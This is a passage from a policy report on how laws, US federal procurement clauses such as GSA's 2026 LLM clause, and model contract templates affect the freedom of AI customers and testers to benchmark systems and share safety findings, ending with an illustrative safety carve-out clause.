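Congress passed a second law against gag clauses in December 2016, this time to protect consumers. Some businesses had put terms in their standard contracts that banned bad reviews or charged customers for writing them. The online retailer KlearGear, for example, demanded $3,500 from a Utah couple over a critical review.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act voids such a term from the start if it prohibits or restricts a customer's review, penalizes the customer for one, or makes the customer hand over the rights to it. The Act also makes it illegal to offer a contract containing the term, even if the term is clearly worded. That goes further than New York's case against Network Associates, in which the state had to show that the wording of the ban on reviews could deceive people.

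The Act's definition of a review matters for AI because it includes a "performance assessment" and "other similar analysis" of a product or service. Suppose a doctor signs up for a chatbot in her own name, asks it 200 medical questions and posts its error rate. If the developer's standard terms forbid her to publish the results, she has a good argument that the Act voids that term. The argument is weaker against a clause that forbids the test itself, because the Act protects communication and does not expressly give anyone a right to run tests.

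The Act probably would not protect a hospital that did the same thing. It covers "an individual who is a party" to a form contract, meaning one with standard terms that the individual had no meaningful chance to negotiate. A hospital is not an individual, and its employees are usually not parties to its contracts. And if the hospital negotiated the terms, the contract may not count as a form contract. These limits exclude most customers able to run a careful test, including small hospitals that have no more choice over the terms than a consumer does.

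The Act still allows contracts to prohibit customers from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and a business can still sue for defamation. The doctor could publish the chatbot's wrong answers, but she might not be able to publish a confidential document the developer had sent her explaining them.

The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Consumer Review Fairness Act. In 2019 the FTC announced settlements with five small businesses, which offered heating repairs, flooring, horse rides, holiday rentals and property management. The FTC did not have to find a customer who had deleted a review, because offering the banned term was enough to violate the Act. This makes enforcement practical even when the main harm is that customers stay silent. But the cases involved small companies that simply banned criticism, and none tested whether the Act covers a technical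 benchmark of an AI model.

No before-and-after study appears to have measured how the Act affected the number or content of reviews. The FTC has enforced the Act, but it is unknown whether customers have reported dangerous products more often since Congress passed it. An effect would be hard to detect, because millions of people review products whose contracts never prohibited reviews, and many customers whose contracts did would not have read the clause.

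In AI, the Act fits published benchmarking restrictions much better than negotiated confidentiality clauses. Extending it to organisations would help universities and small companies that accept a developer's standard terms, but a large hospital with a negotiated contract would still need a different rule.

### Clients of J.P. Morgan and the securities regulator

The SEC based its case against J.P. Morgan Securities on Rule 21F-17, which it adopted in 2011. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding an individual who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

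The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had required employees who were witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without approval from its lawyers. The SEC said it knew of no employee whom KBR had stopped from reporting. The company still paid $130,000, because the wording alone was enough to break the rule, as it later was under the consumer review law.

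The 2024 case over J.P. Morgan's secrecy release is a better guide to AI contracts because the people who signed the release were clients. They were receiving a credit or settlement from the firm, so some may have had unusually good reasons to suspect misconduct. Similarly, a hospital that settles a dispute with a developer about a faulty tool may know more about the fault than any other customer, and the developer has the most reason to ask for silence during the settlement.

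That September the SEC brought a smaller case against Nationwide Planning Associates, a brokerage, and two affiliated investment advisers, again over agreements with clients. The J.P. Morgan case was therefore not an isolated use of the rule, and it also led J.P. Morgan to rewrite its release.

The rule's adoption and enforcement are well documented, but its effect on reports is much harder to establish. The SEC's annual reports show that whistleblower tips rose from about 3,000 in the 2012 financial year to more than 18,000 in 2023. But the SEC adopted the rule as part of a programme that also rewards successful tips, and it paid the first reward in August 2012. The rewards can reach 30% of the money collected in a case, and they probably explain much more of the increase than a change in contract terms does. The totals also combine tips from employees, clients and others. Nobody has isolated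 the rule's effect on clients' reports or on harm to investors.

Rule 21F-17 already applies to AI contracts in a limited way. If a hospital's engineer thought that a developer had lied to investors about the safety of its triage tool, the developer could not use a confidentiality clause to stop the engineer from telling the SEC. The rule does not cover a report that the tool misses sepsis if the developer has not deceived investors. A similar rule for AI would have to cover dangerous flaws as well as legal breaches, protect organisations as well as individuals, and name the agencies that could receive reports.

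With such a rule, the US road-safety regulator could have cited a specific prohibition when it objected to Tesla's agreement with its test drivers. A hospital could send an email without having to rely on a judge's view of public policy. But Rule 21F-17 only protects contact with the regulator, so J.P. Morgan could still ask clients to keep their settlements secret from one another. The same rule for AI would let the hospital report its missed sepsis cases to an agency, but other hospitals using the tool would have to wait for that agency to warn them.

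## US federal purchasing rules

A government can also change a developer's terms when it is a customer. Companies that sell to US federal agencies generally have to accept the government's own clauses, even if they refuse to negotiate with other buyers. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can buy through, wrote such a clause for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause requires sellers to warn the agency about some problems and lets the agency run its own tests, but it does much less for anyone outside the agency.

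### How a clause overrides a developer's terms

Suppose a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buys the triage tool from a reseller, and the tool relies on another company's LLM. The main rulebook for the purchase is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which GSA supplements with its own regulation, the GSAR. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, must include any clause those rules prescribe.

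The contract may also include the developer's standard terms, which might forbid benchmarking. If two documents conflict, an order of precedence decides which prevails. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, GSA's June draft put the AI clause in the highest rank, above all the seller's commercial terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the final clause also prevails over terms that users accept by clicking a button or browsing a website. A nurse who clicks "I agree" at login therefore does not reinstate the benchmarking ban.

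Precedence only settles conflicts between the documents, though. If the developer's terms forbid publishing test results, the hospital could comply with both documents by running a test under the government's clause and keeping the results to itself. The developer could therefore argue that its ban on publication still applies.

Flowdown, the main contractor's duty to put the same terms into its subcontracts, is meant to bind companies further up the supply chain. Without it, the developer in this example has made no promises to the VA. The reseller could have to warn the VA about a flaw that its agreement with the developer forbids it to disclose. The developer's confidentiality clause probably permits disclosures required by law, but under the lower court's reasoning in *Martin Marietta*, a duty that the reseller took on by signing a government contract may not count as a legal requirement.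 The reseller would be safer getting the developer's permission to notify the government before bidding.

### From the March draft to the October clause

On 6 March 2026, GSA published its first draft of the clause, which it planned to add to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which agencies place orders. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned sellers that the clause would override even commercial terms that the government had already accepted. GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to 3 April. In its notice of the planned changes, GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to answer them formally.

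GSA published the second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. It covered only LLMs, whereas the March draft had covered AI in general. A conventional program that predicts sepsis from blood tests and vital signs would therefore have been covered by the first draft but not the second, although it can miss the same patients an LLM could miss.

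On 28 September GSA added the final clause to memo RGO-2026-01. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from the published regulation that an agency can use before formal rulemaking. An earlier version of the memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), allows GSA's contracting officers to use a deviation's new text immediately and requires them to use it in new contracts from its effective date, which for the AI clause was 19 October. They can add it to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the seller must get something in return. A VA hospital that bought its AI tool in 2025 may therefore still have the old terms.

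The memo applies to GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys AI directly from a developer does not have to use the clause. GSA set 6 November as the date for adding the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had set no dates for it.

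| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI generally | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | LLM products that the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
| Notice that the seller broke the clause | None | Within 72 hours, for any known breach | Within 72 hours, for a material breach |
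| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days, if the change is material |
| Suspending use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Companies further up the supply chain | Main contractor answers for them | Flowdown according to each company's role | Flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data |

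### What the seller must report

Both drafts required contractors to report an "incident" to the contracting officer within 72 hours and to send daily updates until they had resolved it. Contractors also had to send a form to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, required the notice to describe what had happened, which data it might have affected and how the contractor would prevent a recurrence.

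These drafts took their definition of an incident from a federal information-security law. The definition covers threats to data and computer systems, and breaches of security rules. The theft of a patient's file would count as an incident, but the tool ranking a sepsis patient as routine probably would not, because the tool's security had not failed.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also objected to this definition, saying that contractors already report security incidents under several other rules. It asked GSA to define AI incidents separately, with their own criteria. The coalition mainly wanted to avoid duplicate reports, but a separate definition could also have required contractors to report medical errors. In its account of the final clause, FedScoop does not say whether GSA adopted one.

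A separate duty requires the contractor to report its own violations of the clause within 72 hours. In June, this duty covered "any known non-adherence", and the clause also said the LLM "must be truthful" when users asked for facts. Together, these terms could have required contractors to report every known factual error within 72 hours. The coalition replied that no LLM can guarantee true answers and that officers would receive many notices about trivial lapses.

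GSA accepted both points. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritise accuracy, and the contractor must give notice only of material violations. These terms are easier to comply with, and officers will probably read the notices they produce. But a dangerous answer from a carefully built system is no longer a breach, so the contractor doesn't have to report it under this clause.

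The seven-day notice is the most useful of the three for safety. The contractor must tell the government about a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the LLM's answers less accurate. Under both drafts, the notice also had to explain the change's purpose, how the seller had evaluated it and any new limitations found. The hospital would need this information if an update made the triage tool worse at spotting sepsis.

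This duty to give notice of changes would not cover a flaw that was there from the first day. The reseller also has to know about a change to report it. The coalition pointed out that a reseller often learns that a developer has altered its model only if the developer publishes release notes. It wanted GSA to require notice only of changes that the reseller knew about or could reasonably discover.

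Another weakness of the March draft was that it let the parties to an individual order revise several paragraphs, including the one on changes to the system. An agency in a hurry could have agreed to drop the seven-day notice, although it could not have given up its right to test in the same way.

Notice before a model changes can help more than notice afterward. Under the March draft, contractors had to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new major version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. The VA hospital could use those 30 days to run the same past cases through both versions and check whether the new one missed more sepsis patients. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model.

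Agencies could also ask for documents about the system's known limitations, performance and test methods. Both drafts limited this to "existing commercial documentation", so a seller that had never measured its error rate had nothing to hand over. Brauneis and Goodman had found the same problem with government algorithms years earlier. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft added an exception for trade secrets. Sellers could use that exception to withhold much of this information, since TechNet had argued that companies treat their evaluation techniques as intellectual property.

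### Testing without the developer's permission

The final clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. A benchmarking restriction like Cohere's therefore does not prevent a federal buyer from running these assessments. The March draft was more detailed. It let the government test at any time with its own questions and required the contractor to provide the tools to run them automatically.

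Under that draft, the tests would have covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A VA hospital, for example, would have tested the version its nurses use, which may differ from the one described in the developer's published safety results.

The March draft also classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors could not use to train or improve a model. A developer that trained on the test questions would have broken the contract, which is better protection than the verbal promise Epoch had for FrontierMath.

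An agency might need outside experts to design a good medical test of an AI system. The licence in the March draft let the government's authorised contractors use the system, so the VA could have hired a university team. The June draft had a narrower licence, which PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed (PSC, 2026). An agency should therefore check what its own contract allows before hiring outside testers.

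The clause gives agencies the right to test but does not require them to. A small agency may have nobody who can write a benchmark or interpret the results. Automated tests also miss some dangers. They can count how many past sepsis cases the tool ranks as routine, but they can't show whether tired nurses would notice and correct the ranking.

If a test goes badly, the agency can stop using the LLM. The earlier drafts let it suspend use until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. The final clause sets no end point, so an agency can act on an early warning and wait until it is satisfied before resuming use. A private hospital with the same tool might keep using it, unaware that the VA had stopped.

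### Who else may see the results

The notices go to the contracting officer and, for some incidents, to CISA. Other hospitals will hear about a flaw only if the agency or the developer passes on the warning.

The March draft barred agencies from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents or information "absent specific legal requirements". The quoted phrase is the usual exception for disclosure compelled by law, applied here to a public body. If a developer had explained in a confidential document why its tool missed sepsis, a VA hospital could not have shared that explanation with a private hospital unless the law specifically required it.

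It is unclear whether this ban survived. The June draft still included "appropriate confidentiality protections" for the documents that agencies requested. FedScoop's account of the final clause does not mention the ban.

Deleting the ban would have a limited effect because the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, already forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. For a VA doctor to share the developer's explanation without legal risk, the contract would probably need to include the developer's consent to such disclosures.

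It is also unclear whether the March draft would have let one agency show the explanation to another. The draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA. This could mean that federal agencies count as a single party, so the VA could send the explanation to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, without disclosing it to an outsider. It could also mean that each agency is a separate "Government". A cautious VA lawyer would probably ask the developer for permission first.

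The agency has a much stronger claim to its own test results. Under the March draft, the government owned the questions, the methods and the LLM's answers. The VA could therefore have argued that it was free to publish its sepsis results or give them to another agency, as long as it did not reveal the developer's confidential information. Government ownership is also its best reply to a developer that relies on a ban on publishing benchmarks, because the two would conflict.

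The March draft did not require agencies to share their test results with anyone, and FedScoop reports no such duty in the final clause. The draft let agencies give results to the contractor to help it fix problems, but said agencies had no obligation to disclose the underlying test data or methods. An agency could still publish its test scores while keeping the questions secret.

A journalist could request the results under the Freedom of Information Act, but would have more trouble getting the developer's own documents. The March ban would have given contractors a written assurance of privacy, which strengthens a confidentiality claim under *Argus Leader*.

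Government secrecy can also stop a warning from spreading. The June draft prohibited contractors from improving their systems with feedback that included government data and confidential information. The coalition objected that a contractor might discover a defect during government work and be unable to fix it in its commercial product, even if the fix contained no government data. The draft restricted only feedback that contained protected information, so it would not have blocked every such fix. But a report about missed patients would almost certainly quote the LLM's outputs, which were government data.

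The final clause adds a definition that could help clarify what a developer may disclose. "Government usage context" means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how it works or allow a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A developer that told all its customers "the latest version underrates sepsis in older patients" would probably reveal nothing of that kind. Adding that a VA hospital had reported the problem, with the hospital's name, the number of patients and the dates, would be riskier.

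### Resellers caught between two contracts

Industry's most persistent complaint was that GSA had placed duties on companies that could not fulfil them. Many federal contractors resell or adapt another company's LLM. The coalition said the major developers refuse to negotiate their standard terms and do not sign compliance statements for individual customers. It wanted GSA to excuse contractors when the developer refused to change its terms or disclose proprietary information.

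The complaint is credible, and BSA and TechNet said much the same about bargaining power. But if the reseller were excused, the developer could refuse to explain a flaw and the reseller could point to that refusal, without either losing anything. If the reseller remained responsible, it would have a reason to choose a developer that shares more, though this works only if such a developer exists and its model is good enough.

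The coalition also asked GSA to accept published certificates, such as the security approvals that cloud companies already hold, in place of negotiated terms. These certificates can show that a company protects its data well, but they would not show, for example, how often an LLM misses sepsis.

The June draft would have applied to developers directly. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the law firm Holland & Knight explained that the draft's requirements would flow down through the supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. PSC called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use, so they may have no contract with the reseller and may not know that a federal agency uses their model.

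GSA removed the four roles, and the final clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this in the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle is sensible for a data security clause, since a company that never receives the government's data cannot leak it.

Applying the clause only to companies that handle government data works badly for safety information, because the developer usually knows most about the model's flaws. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and receives the VA's prompts, the clause should flow down to it. If the reseller runs a licensed copy instead, the developer probably never handles government data, so the clause doesn't apply to it. The developer's confidentiality clause would still bind the reseller, and the developer would have no duty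 to warn the VA.

The main contractor must also use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The coalition had asked for a softer standard, "commercially reasonable efforts", for anything that depended on a developer's cooperation. A contractor that never asked the developer about known failures would struggle to show that it had used best efforts.

The coalition's most promising idea was for GSA to negotiate directly with the leading developers and give contractors a list of those that had accepted the government's terms. GSA has far more bargaining power than a reseller, and it would need only one negotiation per developer to win a right to disclose safety information. The coalition suggested this to spare its members the work, but it could also benefit smaller agencies and their patients.

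The debate between industry and GSA was mainly about subjects other than whether one hospital could warn another. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's rules against ideological bias. At a public session in July, GSA officials said they wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly (Alston & Bird, 2026).

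GSA responded to its critics mostly by changing the text. It softened the language on bias, excluded AI that contractors use only internally, and capped what a contractor must pay to remove an LLM after a termination at 25% of the affected order. The coalition had also wanted to exclude AI features inside ordinary commercial products, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had reduced duplicate burdens and improved the clause's "commercial workability". Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

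### Three White House memos

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to ask for when they buy AI. Its memos bind only agencies, so a seller has no obligations under them until an agency puts the terms in a contract.

M-24-18, issued in 2024, was the broadest of these memos on safety reporting. It directed agencies buying AI that affected people's rights or safety to obtain documentation, secure the ability to test and monitor the system, and have sellers report serious incidents and malfunctions. A triage tool's repeated failure to detect sepsis would fit the word "malfunction" far better than it would fit the security definition in GSA's drafts. The memo also encouraged agencies to share what they learned about buying AI.

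OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which puts more weight on speed and competition. The coalition quotes the new memo's instruction that agencies make it "easy for vendors to offer state-of-the-art AI capabilities". The memo still calls for contract terms that let agencies monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks. It also directs GSA to create an online collection of purchasing resources, open only to federal agencies, that includes sample contract language.

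If the VA persuaded a developer to accept a safety carve-out, other agencies could quickly copy the wording from that collection. But the collection covers contract language, and federal hospitals would be much more likely to spot a rare fault if they also shared their failure reports and test results, as in the earlier 50-customer example.

M-26-04, a memo from December 2025, deals with political bias and accuracy in LLMs. Agencies must obtain a basic set of documents, including the developer's acceptable-use policy and a model card or similar summary of what the model can do and where it fails. They must also have a way for users to report bad outputs. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as evaluation results, but the memo advises them not to demand sensitive technical details such as model weights.

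These documents would help a VA hospital choose a tool and notice errors. But the memo mostly covers what the developer gives the agency, so the agency would still have to check its contract before sharing a confidential evaluation with anyone else.

### The federal ban on internal gag agreements

An older clause, FAR 52.203-19, appears in most federal contracts. It prohibits a contractor from requiring its employees or subcontractors to sign or comply with confidentiality agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse. The contractor must also tell them that any earlier restriction of this kind no longer applies, a requirement similar to the annual letters under the Cures Act rule.

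The clause protects subcontractors as well as employees, which makes it more relevant to commercial deals than most whistleblower rules. If the reseller hired another company to install the triage tool, the reseller could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop that company from reporting false test results to the VA's inspector general.

But the ban applies only to restrictions that employers place on employees or that main contractors place on subcontractors. A developer that supplies the reseller is neither its employer nor its main contractor, so the ban does not cover the developer's standard confidentiality clause. It also does not cover a promise of secrecy that the VA itself makes to a seller.

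The ban is also limited to reports of waste, fraud or abuse in a government contract, made to an investigator or law enforcement official whom an agency has designated to receive them. An unintentional design flaw may not qualify. A separate federal statute protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a category that fits missed sepsis much better. But that statute only protects individual workers from retaliation and doesn't release their company from its contracts.

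The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025, so contractors should check the version of 52.203-19 in their own contracts. When the Department of Commerce (2025) adopted new text effective January 2026, it told officers to stop using 52.203-15, a different whistleblower clause from the 2009 economic stimulus law, but did not list 52.203-19. This suggests that 52.203-19, which bans internal gag agreements, is still in use, although the rewrite could have changed its wording.

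## Model clauses and safe harbours

Customers outside the US federal government cannot rely on GSA's clause, but they can ask for similar terms, and several organisations have published model wording. Much of this wording requires the seller to tell the customer about problems, but less of it leaves the customer free to tell anyone else. If a hospital finds a problem with a triage tool, for example, other hospitals using the same tool may depend on its freedom to warn them.

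### Four templates compared

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public buyer attaches to its main contract. They carry a disclaimer that they are a working document and not the Commission's official position. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract for Australian government agencies that buy AI as a cloud service.

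The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, offers a vendor agreement for US local governments. The City of San José publishes the Coalition's documents. The *Annual Report for 2025* calls the agreement a "legal addendum for AI systems", but that description leaves unclear what an agency may tell others. The Coalition also asks sellers to describe their products on a form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. For private companies, *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, by Lutz, Rubin and colleagues in the magazine Business Law Today, provides terms to add to an existing services contract.

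The table shows what each template expressly provides. Where a template is silent, the confidentiality clause in the main contract usually decides.

| Question | European Commission | Digital Transformation Agency | GovAI Coalition | Lutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the seller warn the customer? | Yes, if the system breaches the clauses | Yes, about incidents and hazards | Unclear | No |
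| May the customer tell the developer? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| May it tell other customers? | Audit conclusions; the seller's documents under an optional clause | Depends on exceptions to the seller's confidentiality | FactSheet answers, through a shared registry | Main contract decides |
| May it tell an incident database? | As for other customers | Depends on the same exceptions | Unclear | Main contract decides |
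| May it tell a regulator? | As for other customers, plus anything the law requires | Depends on the same exceptions and the law | Unclear | Main contract and the law decide |
| May it tell the public? | As for other customers | Depends on the same exceptions and freedom-of-information law | FactSheet answers may become public | Main contract decides |
| May it test the system? | Yes, through audits | Yes, through optional acceptance tests | Unclear | No express right |
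| May it publish the results? | Audit conclusions | Depends on the same exceptions | Unclear | Main contract decides |

### What the seller must tell the customer

Australia's template has the strongest duty to notify. If a seller customises and monitors the system, it must tell the buyer immediately when an AI incident has occurred or an AI hazard exists, and follow the buyer's reasonable directions. The buyer can add other triggers, such as "incorrect or harmful" outputs. A triage tool's ranking of sepsis patients as routine would clearly meet that description, but it probably would not have met the security-based definition in GSA's drafts.

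The seller must also give 90 days' notice before it retrains or adjusts the model, and explain how the change may affect performance. The buyer can then rerun its acceptance tests. But the Digital Transformation Agency includes error corrections in the changes that need this notice. Read literally, the clause could delay a fix for the missed sepsis cases by three months. Another clause, however, requires the seller to repair faults within a set number of working days. A buyer should exempt urgent safety fixes from the notice period.

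Under the EU clauses, a supplier that has reason to think its system does not conform to them must act and inform the buyer. Whether the system conforms depends partly on an annex in which the buyer sets the required levels of accuracy. If a hospital specifies the share of sepsis cases that the tool must detect, a fall below that figure clearly triggers the duty. A vague annex gives the supplier more room to argue that nothing went wrong.

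The addendum by Lutz and colleagues requires the seller to test for harmful outputs before providing the service and to keep an incident response process, but it does not require the seller to tell the customer about an incident. Instead, it makes the seller liable for losses from reasonable use, even if the system behaved unpredictably. This reverses the hold-harmless clauses in hospital software contracts and removes one of the customer's reasons to hide a failure, but it does not help a customer that has not yet noticed the failure.

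A strong duty to notify could help warnings reach customers that are not allowed to talk to each other. If every hospital's contract contained the Australian clause, a developer that learned of a hazard from one hospital would have to tell them all. This works only if the developer accepts that the hazard exists. If it blames the first hospital's staff for the missed cases, it may tell nobody, and the other hospitals will hear about those cases only if the first hospital is free to speak.

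### What the customer may tell others

The EU clauses give the buyer the clearest permission to share information. Under an optional article on AI registers, the buyer may publish the supplier's technical documentation and instructions for use, or pass them to third parties. The documentation includes test reports and describes the system's performance limits and foreseeable health risks. A public hospital could therefore send the supplier's test reports to another hospital, which an ordinary confidentiality clause would forbid.

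The article on registers covers documents that the supplier wrote and does not mention incident reports. It may conflict with another optional term, which allows the buyer to copy the same documents for internal use. That term makes exceptions for two other articles but not for this one, so a buyer that selects both should add one. The schedule also has no rule about which document prevails if the main contract forbids what the schedule allows.

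The buyer may audit the supplier once a calendar year and again after a "substantial modification". It may publish the conclusions. Suppose a hospital audits its triage tool in January, and staff notice missed sepsis cases in March, after a minor update. If the update was not substantial, the hospital has no right to another audit until next year. It can still demand the information needed to show that the tool complies, but its right to publish covers only audit conclusions.

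The light version of the EU's model clauses for AI procurement is for systems outside the high-risk category, which would probably include a tool that summarises meeting notes. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, this version drops the audit right and the supplier's duty to provide information for a register. A buyer that wants to share safety information about a lower-risk system would have to add those terms back.

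Under Australia's template, additional terms apply only if the buyer agrees to them in writing and the contract lists them. A benchmarking restriction that appears only in terms a user accepts by clicking "I agree" is therefore unenforceable. But the template also protects the seller's confidential information, subject to exceptions. Before signing, a buyer should check that those exceptions allow it to warn another agency.

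The Australian government can also end the contract immediately if the seller, or someone associated with it, embarrasses the buyer or reduces public trust in it. The Digital Transformation Agency's term has no exception for safety warnings, so a seller could lose the contract for publicly reporting a failure in a government service. A safety carve-out should therefore protect the seller's warnings too.

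Lutz and colleagues advise buyers to find out what feedback a seller's other clients have made public, but the addendum gives the buyer no right to publish its own feedback. It does give the buyer ownership of the system's outputs, which helps a buyer that wants to publish a wrong answer the system gave. Ownership would not necessarily override a promise in the main contract to keep information about the product secret.

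### Safe harbours for outside testers

These templates do little for a university researcher who has only accepted the developer's standard terms. A safe harbour could help by protecting people who test or report in good faith under stated conditions. Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall propose one in *Silent Updates*, under which regulators would protect third-party benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, a tester might have to disclose its methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a fixed period.

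Abraham and Bucknall pair this protection with rules on when developers must disclose changes to a model. For example, a large change in the model's dangerous abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, and a changed safety filter would require a logged disclosure. If a developer could forbid outside tests, few people could check whether it had followed these rules. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist the disclosure rules because of the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility.

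Each suggested condition for testers needs more detail. A safe harbour that excludes commercial aims would protect a university but probably not Iterate.ai, whose comparison of commercial systems was also useful to buyers. A hospital choosing between two triage tools falls between the two. Testers who must disclose their methods should still be allowed to keep their test questions secret.

A developer notified of a test in advance could change the model before the test begins. If the tester instead gives notice after collecting its results but before publishing them, the developer could still point out mistakes.

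*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out more detailed conditions. Testers would have to work under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. The safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits and from account suspensions, such as Anthropic's cut-off of OpenAI.

Testers would be protected only if they met the conditions, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had, possibly after the testing was done. This denies protection to people who call an attack "research" only once they are caught, but it leaves honest testers unsure whether they are protected until the dispute ends. The rule would work better if testers' accounts stayed open during the dispute, unless the developer could show an urgent danger.

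The paper also discusses auditors who assess a developer by agreement. They usually have far less money than the developer, and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over an honest report that hurt its share price. But broad protection could create a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm. A safe harbour should stop the developer from suing over good-faith criticism, but if an auditor negligently approves the triage tool and patients die, their families should still be able to sue.

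Developers can offer safe harbours without waiting for legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they publish explicit permission to test, provide channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. Similar promises are common in cybersecurity. Such promises from AI developers would help testers quickly, but a developer could write them narrowly or withdraw them later, and its competitors could decline to make any.

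A useful safe-harbour promise would be part of the developer's standard terms. Unlike Cohere's exceptions for research, it would override any benchmarking or competing-use restriction by name, and keep protecting tests that began before the developer changed its policy.

Testers also need somewhere to send their results. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that can send one report to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google collaborated on the design. FLARE-AI does not change anyone's contract, so customers could reasonably ask these three developers to permit this sharing in their contracts.

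### An illustrative safety carve-out

The clause below is the author's illustration, and a lawyer would need to review it before use. Like the Cures Act rule, it protects reports to authorities more strongly than other disclosures.

> 1. **Permission.** The Customer may test the System for safety. It may disclose a Flaw or Incident, with test results and supporting evidence, to (a) a public authority, (b) any supplier of the System, (c) other customers, (d) an incident database, (e) an independent evaluator and (f) the public.
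> 2. **Limits.** The Customer shall remove personal data unless the law permits its disclosure. Except in reports to a public authority, it shall also leave out source code, model weights and any other trade secret that the recipient does not need to recognise or avoid the danger.
> 3. **Unfixed flaws.** If details would help someone attack the System, the Customer shall notify the Developer and withhold those details from recipients (c) to (f) until the Developer fixes the Flaw or 45 days pass, whichever is sooner. The Customer may warn them of the danger immediately.
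> 4. **No retaliation.** The Developer shall not sue, suspend service, end or refuse to renew the contract, or worsen its terms because of a test or disclosure made in good faith under this clause.
> 5. **Precedence.** This clause overrides every other term, including terms that users accept online. The Developer shall obtain matching permission from its suppliers.

"Flaw" and "Incident" have the meanings used throughout this report. Neither term requires anyone to have broken the law. Several whistleblower rules do require this, so they would not protect the nurse who noticed the missed sepsis cases.

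A developer will probably object most to public disclosure, because a mistaken report could damage its sales before it can reply. A customer that has to compromise could give up the right to disclose publicly but keep the right to report to regulators, which can order a fix, and to other customers and databases, which can combine reports of a rare failure. The developer may also worry that heavy testing will slow the service or look like an attack. The parties could agree to limit the volume of testing, provided the limit still allows a meaningful test.

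Under a safe harbour that still protects trade secrets, a hospital could disclose that an update made its AI diagnostic tool underrate sepsis in older patients, even if it learned this from the developer, but it could not publish the formula the tool uses to weight each symptom. Developers may object that customers are poor judges of what counts as a trade secret. They can reduce the risk of mistaken disclosures by including a short explanation that customers may share with others in each safety notice.

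A report can be useful without patients' records or design secrets. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product. Some evidence, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to share under any contract, so FLARE-AI includes guidance for those cases.

Security staff may object that 45 days is too short to repair a difficult flaw, and that the customer could then publish a working attack before the repair is ready. A longer period is reasonable for software that each hospital must update itself, but when the model runs on the developer's own servers, one repair can reach every customer. The parties could let an independent coordinator extend the deadline once. If the developer could extend it alone, the delay might never end. The delay does not apply to accidental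 failures, such as a model failing to detect sepsis.

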